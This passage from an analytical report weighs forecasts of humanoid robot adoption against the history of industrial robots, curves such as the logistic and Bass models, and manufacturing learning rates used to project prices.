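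| 1985–1991 | United States | 20,000 | 37,000 | 11% | 3,000 to 5,000 (sales in 1990) |
| 1991–2005 | United States | 37,000 | 158,000 | 11% | 18,000 (North American orders) |
| 2021–2024 | China | Over 1 million | 2 million | 26% | 295,000 |
| 2018–2025 | World | Under 2.5 million | 5 million | At least 10% | Over 600,000 |

The average growth rate of the robot stock depends heavily on the starting year. The stock grew by 27% a year from a single robot in 1961 to five million in 2025. Measured from the 2,585 robots of 1974, it grew by 16% a year, and from the 99,000 of 1984, by 10%. The first average is high mostly because a few hundred new machines could double the total in the early years. For a forecast that starts with about 10,000 humanoids, the 1970s are the closest match. The countries in Tani's study had about that many industrial robots in 1978, and it took another 47 years for the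 stock to reach five million.

If the stock of humanoids grew by 44% a year, as the total stock of industrial robots did in its fastest decade, it would rise from 10,000 in 2025 to about 90 million in 2050. That would be a remarkable success, but less than a tenth of what Morgan Stanley forecasts. Japan's stock of industrial robots grew faster than the total, by 52% a year between 1974 and 1984. At that rate, there would be about 370 million humanoids in 2050. Both projections assume 25 years of growth at a rate that industrial robots reached in their best ten.

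### Why adoption was slow and uneven

Most factory jobs did not suit a robot until someone had rearranged the work around it. *When the Robots Punch In*, a magazine article from the 1980s, noted that factories usually had to redesign the shop floor to make room for robots. General Motors planned to have 5,000 robots on assembly work by 1990, more than on any other task. Hunt and Hunt observed that GM would install most of these after 1985, and that doing so seemed to depend on better robots, a reorganized factory, or both. In 2000, the largest use of robots in North America was still moving materials.

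In a survey of experts that Hunt and Hunt describe, the robot arm accounted for only 30% of the cost of a complete system. At that share, a $30,000 robot would come with $70,000 of other equipment, and halving the robot's price would make the system only 15% cheaper. According to the Chicago Fed, buyers also ran into unforeseen problems in getting the machines to run, which often reduced the productivity gains.

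Wages also affected how quickly robots spread, but not in a simple way. A US Commerce Department analyst told the Los Angeles Times that robots spread faster in Japan and Germany because labor there was scarcer and more expensive. Tani compared wages with robot use in 1984 and found that wages explained 81% of the differences among seven countries, but only 19% when the United States was added. At that year's exchange rates, American manufacturing workers earned $9.19 an hour and Japanese workers $6.82, so by this measure the United States should have been ahead. The dollar was unusually strong in 1984, which explains some of the mismatch. Scarce labor may also have been a stronger motive than expensive labor.

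A few industries bought most of the robots. In China in 2025, electronics makers installed 96,400 robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, which together made up 72% of the country's total. In the United States, carmakers installed 13,500 of about 38,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), although the growth that year came from food companies and from firms outside manufacturing. Car and electronics plants make large numbers of similar products, so they can spread the cost of setting up a robot over many units. But when one of these industries has a bad year, robot makers do too, as happened to GMFanuc.

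Only about 2% of American businesses were using or testing robotics, according to RTInsights' *Reality Check*, which draws on a 2018 Census Bureau survey described in *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020). That figure includes restaurants, greenhouses and many other businesses with little use for an industrial arm. In transportation equipment, primary metals, and plastic and rubber products, which suit robots better, more than 30% of workers were at plants that had them, according to preliminary estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020). Firms that use robots also tend to be larger, and can afford a failed installation that a small company may not survive.

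When American regions were ranked by the number of robots in manufacturing, the top tenth had most of the robots and the bottom half had almost none, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* calls the regions where robots are concentrated "robot hubs", and found that the best predictor of whether a plant had robots was whether other plants nearby had them. This is roughly what one would expect if firms copy one another. Mansfield had proposed a model of adoption as imitation in 1961 and used it for dozens of inventions, including the diesel locomotive. His *Robots and the Imitation Process* (1990) applied the model to industrial robots in Japan and the United States. But imitation is hard to tell apart from shared circumstances. Plants in Michigan may have robots because their neighbors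 do, or because all of them make car parts and can call on the same engineers.

A humanoid that could walk into an unchanged workplace and learn a job there would not need a redesigned shop floor or most of the extra equipment, which were among the biggest obstacles to industrial robots. This is the best reason to think that humanoids could spread faster. But a humanoid is still a capital good, which companies can put off buying in a recession, as American manufacturers did in 1982, and small firms would still have more to lose from a bad purchase. The American engineers who tried to copy human abilities in the 1980s also built machines that cost too much and broke down too often. Humanoid makers have far better software, but they have yet to show that their robots can avoid these problems.

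### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Magazines published many articles about robots in the early 1980s, and some of the predictions were absurd. One pair of writers expected the United States to have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by then, which implied at least ten technicians per robot. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University suggested that robots might replace all machine operators in manufacturing by 2025. That year has passed, and the world has one industrial robot for every 66 manufacturing employees.

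The serious forecasts are a better test, because they came from people who knew the industry. Hunt and Hunt collected several of them before making their own:

- The Robot Institute of America was the industry's trade association.
- Laura Conigliaro and Paul Aron worked for securities firms and followed the robot industry for investors.
- The "Delphi" survey, by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers, questioned a panel of experts in several rounds so that their views would converge.
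- Engelberger was still running Unimation, the country's leading robot maker.

| Forecast for the United States in 1990 | Robots in use | Robots sold that year |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | – |
| Robot Institute of America | 75,000–100,000 | – |
| Aron | About 95,000 | 21,575 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 31,350 |
| Delphi survey | 150,000 | 33,333 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 40,000 |
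| What happened | About 37,000 (1991) | 3,000–5,000 |

Every forecast was too high. The highest forecasts of the stock of robots were four times the actual figure, and forecasts of yearly sales were 4 to 13 times too high. Hunt and Hunt set out to correct the hype, arguing that physical, financial and human limits always slow the spread of a new production technology, but even the low end of their range was a third too high.

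Several of these forecasters had robots or shares to sell, but companies that bought robots were just as wrong. Up to 90% of the Delphi panel came from companies that used robots, and the panel's forecast was among the highest. General Motors, which would be spending its own money, had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. This weakens the common argument for humanoids that large companies would not announce big plans for a technology unless they had good reason to think it would work.

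For several years the forecasts also seemed to be coming true. A constant growth rate from 3,400 robots in 1980 to the forecast 150,000 in 1990 would have meant about 22,600 in 1985. The actual number was 20,000, slightly above the roughly 19,000 implied by Hunt and Hunt's highest forecast. The boldest forecasters looked nearly right at that point, and the skeptics too cautious, but carmakers then cut their orders. The present boom in humanoid shipments is real, but a forecast that fits the first five years can still be wrong by a factor of four after ten.

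The forecasters were right about the direction, but the high forecasts came true 10 to 15 years late. The American stock of robots passed 100,000 by about 2000 and 150,000 by about 2005. Revenue was late too. The Motoman executive remembered hearing in the early 1980s that the industry would reach $1 billion in sales by 1990, and it did so in the late 1990s. A similar delay would move a billion humanoids from 2050 to the 2060s, which would matter to many investors but make little difference to a long-run history. The delay could be longer, though, because the longer a forecast relies on very fast growth, the later it comes true once growth drops to an ordinary rate.

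### When the forecast was too low

Forecasts for industrial robots have sometimes been too low as well. In September 2025, IFR expected factories to install 575,000 robots that year, 6% more than in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025). They installed more than 600,000, a rise of 11%. The forecast was about 4% too low, even though almost three quarters of the year had passed when IFR published it.

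The error in the global total was small partly because larger errors for individual countries canceled out. IFR had expected slight growth in Japan, where installations fell by 19%. It saw potential for growth of 10% a year in China, where installations rose by 20%. The difference in China was almost 30,000 robots, more than the whole global shortfall. China now makes up nearly three fifths of the market, so the accuracy of a global forecast depends largely on predicting Chinese investment.

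A 4% error in a single year is much smaller than the errors of the 1980s, but the two are hard to compare because IFR was forecasting a few months ahead for a mature product, while Hunt and Hunt were forecasting eight years ahead for a new one. If growth beat the forecast by five percentage points every year, as it did in 2025, installations would be about 60% above the forecast after ten years. So far, growth has beaten the forecast by that much once, after four years in which installations hardly grew.

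The International Federation of Robotics has since raised its forecasts. It now expects 655,000 industrial robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of nearly 8% a year from 2025. It is much more cautious about humanoids and rules out their mass adoption in factories or homes in the near and medium term.

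## Choosing comparison cases and a growth curve

A billion humanoids by 2050 looks very unlikely if their numbers grow like those of industrial robots, but easy if they grow like those of robot dogs. Anyone who wants a particular verdict can usually find a product whose history supports it, and an opponent can answer with another. Epoch AI calls this "reference class tennis" and mentions fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Their growth shows that physical things can multiply very fast, but it is weak evidence about machines.

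### How much the choice matters

Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 production for each type of robot and its doubling time since 2022. The last column below applies each doubling time to the 16,000 humanoids they count for 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Humanoids made in 2035 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 17 billion |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months | 66 million |
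| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 200,000 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | 33 million | 42 months | 120,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 37,000 |

Extending the present trend in humanoids gives the highest result, two new robots a year for every person alive, so that trend is certain to slow down. The lowest result is barely more than the highest count for 2025. Morgan Stanley's forecast requires the stock to double about every 18 months, slower than humanoids and robot dogs are growing now but faster than everything else in the table.

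Much of the spread in doubling times comes from the products' ages. Drones, vacuums and arms already sell in large numbers, and products that do so rarely double quickly. A fairer comparison looks at each product when similar numbers were in use. In the late 1970s, when factories had about 10,000 industrial robots, the stock was doubling every 23 months, not every eight years. That is much closer to the 18 months Morgan Stanley's forecast requires, though still too slow to reach a billion humanoids by 2050.

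Denain and Rivière trust the trend in robot dogs more than the one in humanoids, because the humanoid trend starts from such a small base. They still give the humanoid trend some weight, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage. Investment in automated production lines, which humanoid makers have hardly begun, could also keep the growth going.

### Reasons for and against each case

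Robot arms have the longest record, and factories would use humanoids for some of the same jobs. But they spread slowly largely because companies had to rearrange the workplace around them, and a capable humanoid would not require that. The comparison is still fair for robots like Tesla's, which do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. It would be much weaker if humanoids could learn new jobs in ordinary workplaces.

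Robot dogs are the robots in production most similar to humanoids. Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids, also has about 40% of the world market for robot dogs. Chinese makers now sell the simplest models for around $1,600, more than 90% below the prices of the American company Boston Dynamics. Customers use the robots for inspection, security and surveillance, so at least some of the demand comes from useful work. However, a robot dog mostly has to walk and doesn't need hands, which are one of the main things holding back Tesla's humanoid.

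Robot vacuums show that households will buy robots by the tens of millions. This matters most for Bank of America's forecast, which puts most humanoids in homes. But a vacuum does one task and does little harm when it fails. Drones give more reason for optimism about production. During the war with Russia, Ukrainian workshops without traditional factories came to make more than two million drones a year. But the main potential bottleneck for drones is the propeller, which is far easier to mass-produce than the precision gearboxes humanoids need.

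Cars are the best evidence that people will buy a large, expensive machine by the billion. About 1.7 billion motor vehicles were in use in 2023, according to a Japanese industry count cited in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026). Reaching that number took more than a century. Humanoids could spread faster because they are supposed to use existing buildings, whereas cars also needed roads, gas stations and repair shops. But early cars could already take their buyers places, while most of today's humanoids cannot yet do much useful work.

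Self-driving taxis share the hardest problem facing humanoids, which is that their software has to cope with places nobody has arranged for it. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu et al., 2025) cites a review of earlier forecasts for cars that drive themselves under at least some conditions. None of those forecasts had come true by September 2022. Companies and investors had been more optimistic than public agencies and researchers. American regulators have since let driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so the forecasters, like the robot forecasters of the 1980s, seem to have been wrong more about the date than the direction.

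The comparison with self-driving cars may be too harsh for some jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* notes that self-driving cars have to be safer than human drivers, and expects institutions to demand better-than-human performance from robots in some areas, which could hold back demand for years. In a warehouse, a robot clumsier than a person may be good enough. But humanoids have a harder task in one respect, because they have to pick up objects that a self-driving car only has to avoid.

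The most discouraging case is Pepper, a humanoid that has already failed. The Japanese technology group SoftBank sold Pepper as a partial answer to labor shortages, but it struggled to find customers around the world, and SoftBank stopped production in 2020 after making 27,000, according to Nussey's *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*. Denain and Rivière count 16,000 humanoids for 2025, so one company has already made humanoids on roughly today's scale and then stopped. Fortune (2021) reported that Pepper could keep eye contact and make limited small talk, but the software meant to give it emotions switched between them too quickly and unnaturally. Fortune grouped it with Honda's ASIMO and Sony's QRIO, two earlier Japanese humanoids that were impressive but impractical.

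Pepper could never do manual work, and its AI was much worse than that of the robots of 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about a robot that can do a warehouse job. But by Counterpoint Research's count, most humanoids still go to entertainment, research, data production and reception work, which are much the same markets Pepper worked in. Pepper's failure is therefore a good reason not to treat sales of show and reception robots as the start of a boom in robot labor.

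None of these products resembles a humanoid closely enough to be the only comparison, so it makes more sense to use each one for a different part of the forecast. Cars are useful for judging how many machines people might eventually own, self-driving taxis for judging how late the software could be, and robot dogs for judging how fast production can grow in the meantime. Forecasters should choose the cases before looking up their growth rates, because afterward it is too easy to find reasons for choosing the ones that give the answer they prefer.

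### Sudden jumps in demand

If humanoids suddenly became useful, production might grow much faster than in any of these peacetime trends. Denain and Rivière used the wartime cases below to estimate how much faster. A growth factor of 1.25 means growth of 25% a year, and the speed-up is the later growth factor divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Speed-up |
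|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

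Denain and Rivière's range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers the four middle rows, which they consider the most comparable. Rubber is above the range and drones are below it. The drone figure is surprisingly low given how quickly Ukraine's output rose. This is probably because the table uses world production, which may already have been large before the war.

The choice of comparison cases strongly affects the forecast. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, makers produce 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and production doubles every nine months, a growth factor of about 2.5 a year. A speed-up of 1.4 raises that factor to 3.5, which gives production of about 9 million a year three years later. A speed-up of 2.2 gives about 34 million. Denain and Rivière round this range to 10 to 30 million. The figure for drones would give about 5 million, and the figure for rubber would give over 300 million,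 three times the world's output of cars.

The growth rate before the shock matters too. If humanoid production had been growing at only 9% a year, like that of robot arms, a speed-up of 2.2 would give fewer than 3 million humanoids. A shock also may not multiply growth by the same amount at every starting rate, because a product that is already growing very fast has less room to speed up. American tanks are the best check on this, since their output was already growing by a factor of 2.57, almost exactly what the scenario assumes for humanoids. Their speed-up of 1.7 would imply about 17 million humanoids a year. But tank growth depended on wartime orders, and output dropped sharply as soon as the orders stopped.

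### What studies of other technologies have found

Economists call the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. The lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years around an average of 47 in an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008).

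Newer technologies have spread faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, applied a similar method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 65 years for tractors, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G phone networks.

These figures are easy to misuse. The lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people have it, and the 4G figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues dated electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and so found a lag of 37 years. For humanoids, an average lag counted from ASIMO, which Honda introduced in 2000, would end in about 2041. If the count begins with the first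 humanoid that can do general work, the lag has not started, because no such robot exists yet.

A company can send better software to every humanoid overnight, but it has to build the bodies one by one, as it would tractors or trucks. The short lags for digital technologies are therefore a better guide to how fast a working robot could improve than to how fast people could get one.

Energy research has concentrated on growth rates. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) studied how fast the world could build electrolyzers, machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity. They started with wind and solar power, the fastest-growing energy technologies on record. Between 1995 and 2010, when wind and solar grew fastest, their capacity rose by an average of 39% a year worldwide and 50% a year in the European Union.

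They then collected 11 faster cases, including American aircraft and ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. The average growth rate was 126% a year, but only American wartime production exceeded 100%. (They left out COVID-19 vaccinations, which spread faster still.)

Bank of America's forecast of three billion humanoids requires growth of 43% a year for 35 years, a slightly faster rate than that of wind and solar worldwide, and for longer. Morgan Stanley's forecast requires 58% a year for 25 years. Musk's forecasts require 151% or 185% a year for more than a decade, faster than the average of the emergency cases. No case in either group supports growth that fast for that long. Still, the growth rates in these cases are not physical limits. Odenweller and colleagues note that the growth of wind and solar mainly reflects how much governments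 supported them when they were still uncompetitive. A robot that cost much less than a worker would not need a subsidy.

High percentage growth rates are also easiest to achieve while a technology is small. Later, a more useful measure is how much of the whole market it can gain in a year. *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2021) uses this measure. In the countries where growth had stabilized, onshore wind's growth typically peaked at 0.8% of the electricity supply a year, and solar's at 0.6%. Countries that started later moved through the early stages faster but did not reach higher peak growth rates.

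If the total market were three billion humanoids, 0.8% would be 24 million a year, while Morgan Stanley's forecast requires an average of about 67 million a year from the mid-2030s. The analogy is loose, because power companies replace plants that last for decades, whereas an employer can save on wages from the first month. But it suggests that forecasters should not assume latecomers will make up for a slow start.

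All of these studies are biased toward successful technologies. Odenweller and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded, and Fink and colleagues chose ones that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. An average over such cases can help estimate how fast a humanoid might spread if it succeeds. It leaves out failures like Pepper, so forecasters have to estimate the probability of failure separately.

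### The logistic and Bass curves

A comparison case gives a speed, but a forecast for 2050 also needs a curve, since no product grows at the same rate forever. The standard choice is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the stock approaches a ceiling:

dN/dt = k × N × (1 − N/L)

Here N is the number of robots in use, k is the early growth rate, L is the ceiling, and dN/dt is how fast N is growing. The term in parentheses slows growth as N rises. It is close to 1 when there are few robots and falls to 0 at the ceiling. N grows fastest when it reaches half the ceiling.

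The Bass curve, named after the marketing researcher Frank Bass, separates two reasons for buying. Duboz and colleagues used it to forecast sales of self-driving cars:

n(t) = pM + (q − p) × N(t) − (q/M) × N(t)²

In this formula, n(t) is the number of new buyers in a year, N(t) is the number who have bought so far, and M is the number who will ever buy. The coefficient p stands for people who buy on their own initiative, and q for people who buy because others have. Mansfield had the second group in mind when he described the spread of robots as imitation.

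Both curves are best suited to counting how many potential users have adopted a product. Humanoid forecasts count robots, and a logistics company that adopts them might buy one or ten thousand. Counting robots instead of adopters can change the shape of the curve. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when measured by how intensively people use them.

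### Why early sales do not reveal the ceiling

The more serious problem is that the ceiling, which matters most to a forecast for 2050, has almost no effect on the early part of the curve. This follows from the solution of the logistic equation:

N(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L/N₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))

N₀ is the stock at the start. Let E(t) = N₀ × e^(kt) be the stock that would exist if growth were purely exponential, with no ceiling at all. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by E(t)/L gives

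N(t) = E(t) ÷ (1 + (E(t) − N₀)/L)

The ceiling now appears only once, dividing the number of robots added so far. If that number is 1% of the ceiling, the logistic stock is about 1% below the exponential one. If it is 0.001%, the difference is too small to measure.

Suppose that 10,000 humanoids were in use in 2025 and that the stock at first doubles every year. The table compares a ceiling of 10 million, which would make humanoids a niche product, with one of 3 billion.

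| Year | Stock with a ceiling of 10 million | Stock with a ceiling of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2028 | 79,400 | 80,000 |
| 2030 | 310,000 | 320,000 |
| 2032 | 1.1 million | 1.3 million |
| 2035 | 5.1 million | 10.2 million |
| 2040 | 9.7 million | 295 million |
| 2045 | 10 million | 2.3 billion |

The two paths differ by 3% in 2030, even though one ceiling is 300 times the other. The published counts for 2025 differ by a factor of five, so they can't reveal a 3% gap. Even a perfect count would do little to tell the paths apart, because the growth rate is uncertain too. If the stock grew by 98.8% a year instead of 100%, the path with the higher ceiling would reach 310,000 robots in 2030, the same as the path with the lower ceiling.

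The Bass curve has the same weakness. While few people have bought, its last term is negligible, and sales are roughly pM + (q − p) × N(t). Forecasters can therefore estimate the product of p and M from early data, but not M itself. Duboz and colleagues had too little data to estimate p for self-driving cars, so they took a value of 0.002 from studies of other new car technologies. With that value, a market of 3 billion buyers would mean 6 million sales in the first year, and a market of 10 million would mean 20,000. Humanoid sales look much closer to 20,000, but this doesn't show that the market is small, because a smaller p would fit the larger market just as well.

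Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem is worse if the true curve is not exactly logistic. In one of their examples, growth is purely exponential until the stock reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows. Even an unlimited number of perfect measurements before that point would not reveal the ceiling. They also point out that the first buyers of a technology often differ from later ones. If the two groups behave differently, early sales can't be used to predict where the curve will bend. This matters for humanoids because their first buyers mostly want them for research, entertainment or producing training data for AI.

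Skeptics can make the opposite mistake, because a curve fitted to early data tends to level off too soon. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs often choose a ceiling that is too low, and recommends using the highest one the procedure gives. Sandberg and colleagues describe a July 2020 study that used such a curve to predict a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. The American robot slump of 1987 looked like saturation and could have misled a forecaster in the same way, but the number of robots in American factories rose almost eightfold between 1985 and 2005.

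A forecaster therefore has to find the ceiling another way, such as by counting the jobs and homes in which a humanoid would be worth its price.

### Five curves fitted to a bank's scenario

Zaccone and colleagues compared five growth curves for humanoids. Since no long record of humanoid numbers exists, they constructed a series that starts with an estimate of 10,000 robots in 2025 and ends with Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion in 2050. For the years between, they scaled up the bank's scenario for the United States, which rises from 40,000 robots in 2030 to 62.7 million in 2050. The American scenario has 8.4 million robots in 2040, or 13.4% of its 2050 total, so they put the global figure for 2040 at 134 million.

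Every curve had to pass through the first and last data points and was judged by how well it matched the points in between. The Gompertz curve is an S-curve that starts to slow earlier than the logistic. The Trachenko–Zaccone equation, which came from the physics of glass, lets the growth rate change exponentially with the size of the stock.

| Curve | Adjustable parameters for its shape | Typical error |
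|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | A factor of 7 |
| Logistic | 1 | 59% |
| Gompertz | 1 | 21% |
| Trachenko–Zaccone | 2 | 10% |
| Generalized Trachenko–Zaccone | 3 | 3% |

The curve's error of 3% over a 100,000-fold increase is no evidence that a billion humanoids will exist in 2050. After the first year, the numbers it matches are forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts rather than counts of robots. Zaccone and colleagues also fixed the billion in advance, so no result could have contradicted it. If Morgan Stanley had forecast 100 million along a similar path, a curve with three adjustable parameters would probably have matched that about as well.

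A statistical penalty for extra parameters does not solve this. It helps decide which curve best describes the scenario, and the generalized curve still scores far better. But 11 of the 12 points come from a single smooth scenario, so the 12 are not independent observations. Zaccone and colleagues say that the fit is not evidence of predictive accuracy and that only real counts of robots can provide a decisive test.

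The exercise still shows what the bank's scenario requires. The best-fitting curve has about 626,000 humanoids in use in 2030, 13 million in 2035 and 137 million in 2040. The number in use grows by 129% a year until 2030, 84% a year from 2030 to 2035, 60% a year from 2035 to 2040, and an average of 22% a year in the 2040s. Wind and solar power averaged 39% annual growth in their best years, so the scenario is most demanding in the 2030s, when there would already be millions of robots.

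By contrast, the bank's figure of 626,000 humanoids in 2030 would not be very hard to reach. IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 in that year alone. If IDC is right, the world will be ahead of the bank's scenario. This would not confirm a billion by 2050, though many people will probably think it does, because a path with a ceiling of 10 million could also pass through 626,000 in 2030. The two paths only separate clearly around 2035, when the bank's scenario exceeds 10 million humanoids.

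## Testing price forecasts against manufacturing learning rates

To estimate how many jobs and homes a humanoid robot would be worth buying for, forecasters must first predict its price. They usually assume a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total number made doubles, based on past products such as airplanes and solar panels.

### Wright's law

The formula behind the learning rate is called Wright's law, after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplanes:

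C = a × X^b

C is the average cost of a unit, X is the number made so far, and a is the cost of the first one. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^b, so the learning rate is

LR = 1 − 2^b

An exponent of −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and −0.15 gives 10%. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same two formulas to project the cost of power plants that nobody has built yet.

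Suppose that manufacturers have made about 80,000 humanoids so far and that each now costs $35,000 to make. Reaching a billion takes log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 80,000), or about 13.6 doublings. The cost on the way there depends on the learning rate:

| Humanoids made in total | Doublings from 80,000 | Cost at 5% | Cost at 10% | Cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.6 | $29,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
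| 10 million | 7.0 | $24,000 | $17,000 | $7,400 |
| 100 million | 10.3 | $21,000 | $12,000 | $3,500 |
| 1 billion | 13.6 | $17,000 | $8,000 | $1,700 |

The starting count makes little difference. If manufacturers had made only 40,000 humanoids, there would be one more doubling, and the last figure would be $1,300 instead of $1,700. But raising the learning rate from 10% to 20% cuts the cost of the billionth robot to a fifth. At a learning rate of about 9%, that robot would cost $10,000.

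The low prices in the bottom row also come late. The first 3.6 doublings take fewer than a million robots, while the last 3.3 take 900 million. Buyers have to pay higher prices before the price falls to $1,700, so a forecaster can't use the $1,700 price to explain why the first hundred million robots would sell.

### How to estimate a learning rate, and how wrong it can be

Taking logarithms turns Wright's law into a straight line, log C = log a + b × log X, whose slope is the exponent. The simplest method is to plot past costs against cumulative production and fit a line. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared yearly changes instead:

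b = Σ(xᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ Σ(xᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is the change in the logarithm of cumulative production in year i, and yᵢ is the change in the logarithm of cost. This method allows for permanent shocks. For example, if a new regulation makes a product more expensive, its cost can keep falling at the old rate from the higher level.

The learning rates implied by their exponents for 51 products include 44% for transistors, 23% for both solar modules and black-and-white televisions, 17% for laser diodes and 5% for wind turbines. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that Ford's Model T, a complicated machine with many moving parts, also followed Wright's law quite well for a time.

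The median of the 51 learning rates is about 34%, but that is no reason to expect 34% for humanoids, because Lafond and colleagues took their data from published studies of learning curves, including many for chemicals, and kept only products that had clearly improved. They suspect that even the traditional figure of 20% reflects a biased choice of early examples. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) point out in *The structure of technological learning* that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as companies built more of them, although South Korea cut its costs. They add that a new technology's learning rate is either impossible to measure or very uncertain.

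Even a well-measured learning rate gives a wide range of future costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. A forecast twice as far ahead therefore had about four times the logarithmic error. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the error, which in its simplest form is

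typical error in log cost = σ × √(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of the yearly random shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the exponent exactly. The formula assumes that production keeps growing at its past rate and that the forecaster knows this.

For solar modules, σ is 0.145. With 40 years of data, a forecast 25 years ahead would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. With five years of data, the typical error would be a factor of six. For a product with the same σ, a forecast of $1,700 would mean roughly $700 to $4,000 with 40 years of data and $300 to $10,000 with five. Makers have sold modern humanoids in quantity for only about three years.

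These ranges have done fairly well in tests. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made forecasts from old data for many technologies and found that the errors followed a single distribution after adjusting for differences between technologies and forecast horizons. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still uses the method of Lafond and colleagues for solar modules.

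### Does making more robots make them cheaper?

Wright's law links cost to cumulative production, but cost might instead fall with time, as better materials, chips and tools become available. This alternative is a general form of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nagy and colleagues found that the two laws predicted costs almost equally well, because cumulative production usually grows at a steady percentage, so one can't tell from the data whether costs fall with production or with time.

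Wright's law and a time trend give very different price forecasts when production suddenly speeds up. Solar modules became about 11% cheaper each year while their cumulative production grew by about 37% a year. If cumulative production had doubled every year instead, Wright's law would predict a price fall of 93% in ten years, while a time trend would still predict 70%. Anyone who forecasts a sudden boom in humanoids and uses Wright's law to predict their price is assuming that the boom itself would cut costs.

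Causation can also run the other way, because a cheaper product sells better. Suppose a new motor design halves the cost of a humanoid and sales then rise tenfold. The data would show a learning rate of about 19%, even if making more robots had not reduced costs at all. Lafond and colleagues say that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established, but not that one causes the other. There is good reason to think that making more robots lowers costs somewhat, since larger orders bring better terms from suppliers and justify automated production lines, but a learning rate estimated from past data may overstate this effect.

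### Robot arms and a forecast for 2025

A 2017 forecast of industrial robot prices can now be tested because its target date has passed. In *Industrial Robot Cost Decline*, the investment firm ARK Invest used a learning rate of 50% to predict that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025, in 2015 dollars, about 65% less than at the time. The Boston Consulting Group expected $24,000 because it thought material costs would stop prices from falling much further. ARK replied that 3D printing and other new methods would let manufacturers use far less material.

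Only seven of the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied had a learning rate of 50% or more, and output of most of those grew slowly. Milk is the extreme case, with a learning rate of 83%, because its cumulative production less than doubled during 78 years of improvements in farming. Slow growth may also have inflated the learning rate for industrial robots, though to a lesser degree. ARK reports that their prices fell by 40% in a decade, which fits a learning rate of 50% only if cumulative production grew by two thirds in that time. If some of the savings came from cheaper electronics rather than from making more robots, faster production would not have lowered the price as quickly as ARK expected.

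Robot makers' gross margins, meaning the share of the price left after production costs, held steady or rose while prices dropped in that decade, which is good evidence that costs fell too.

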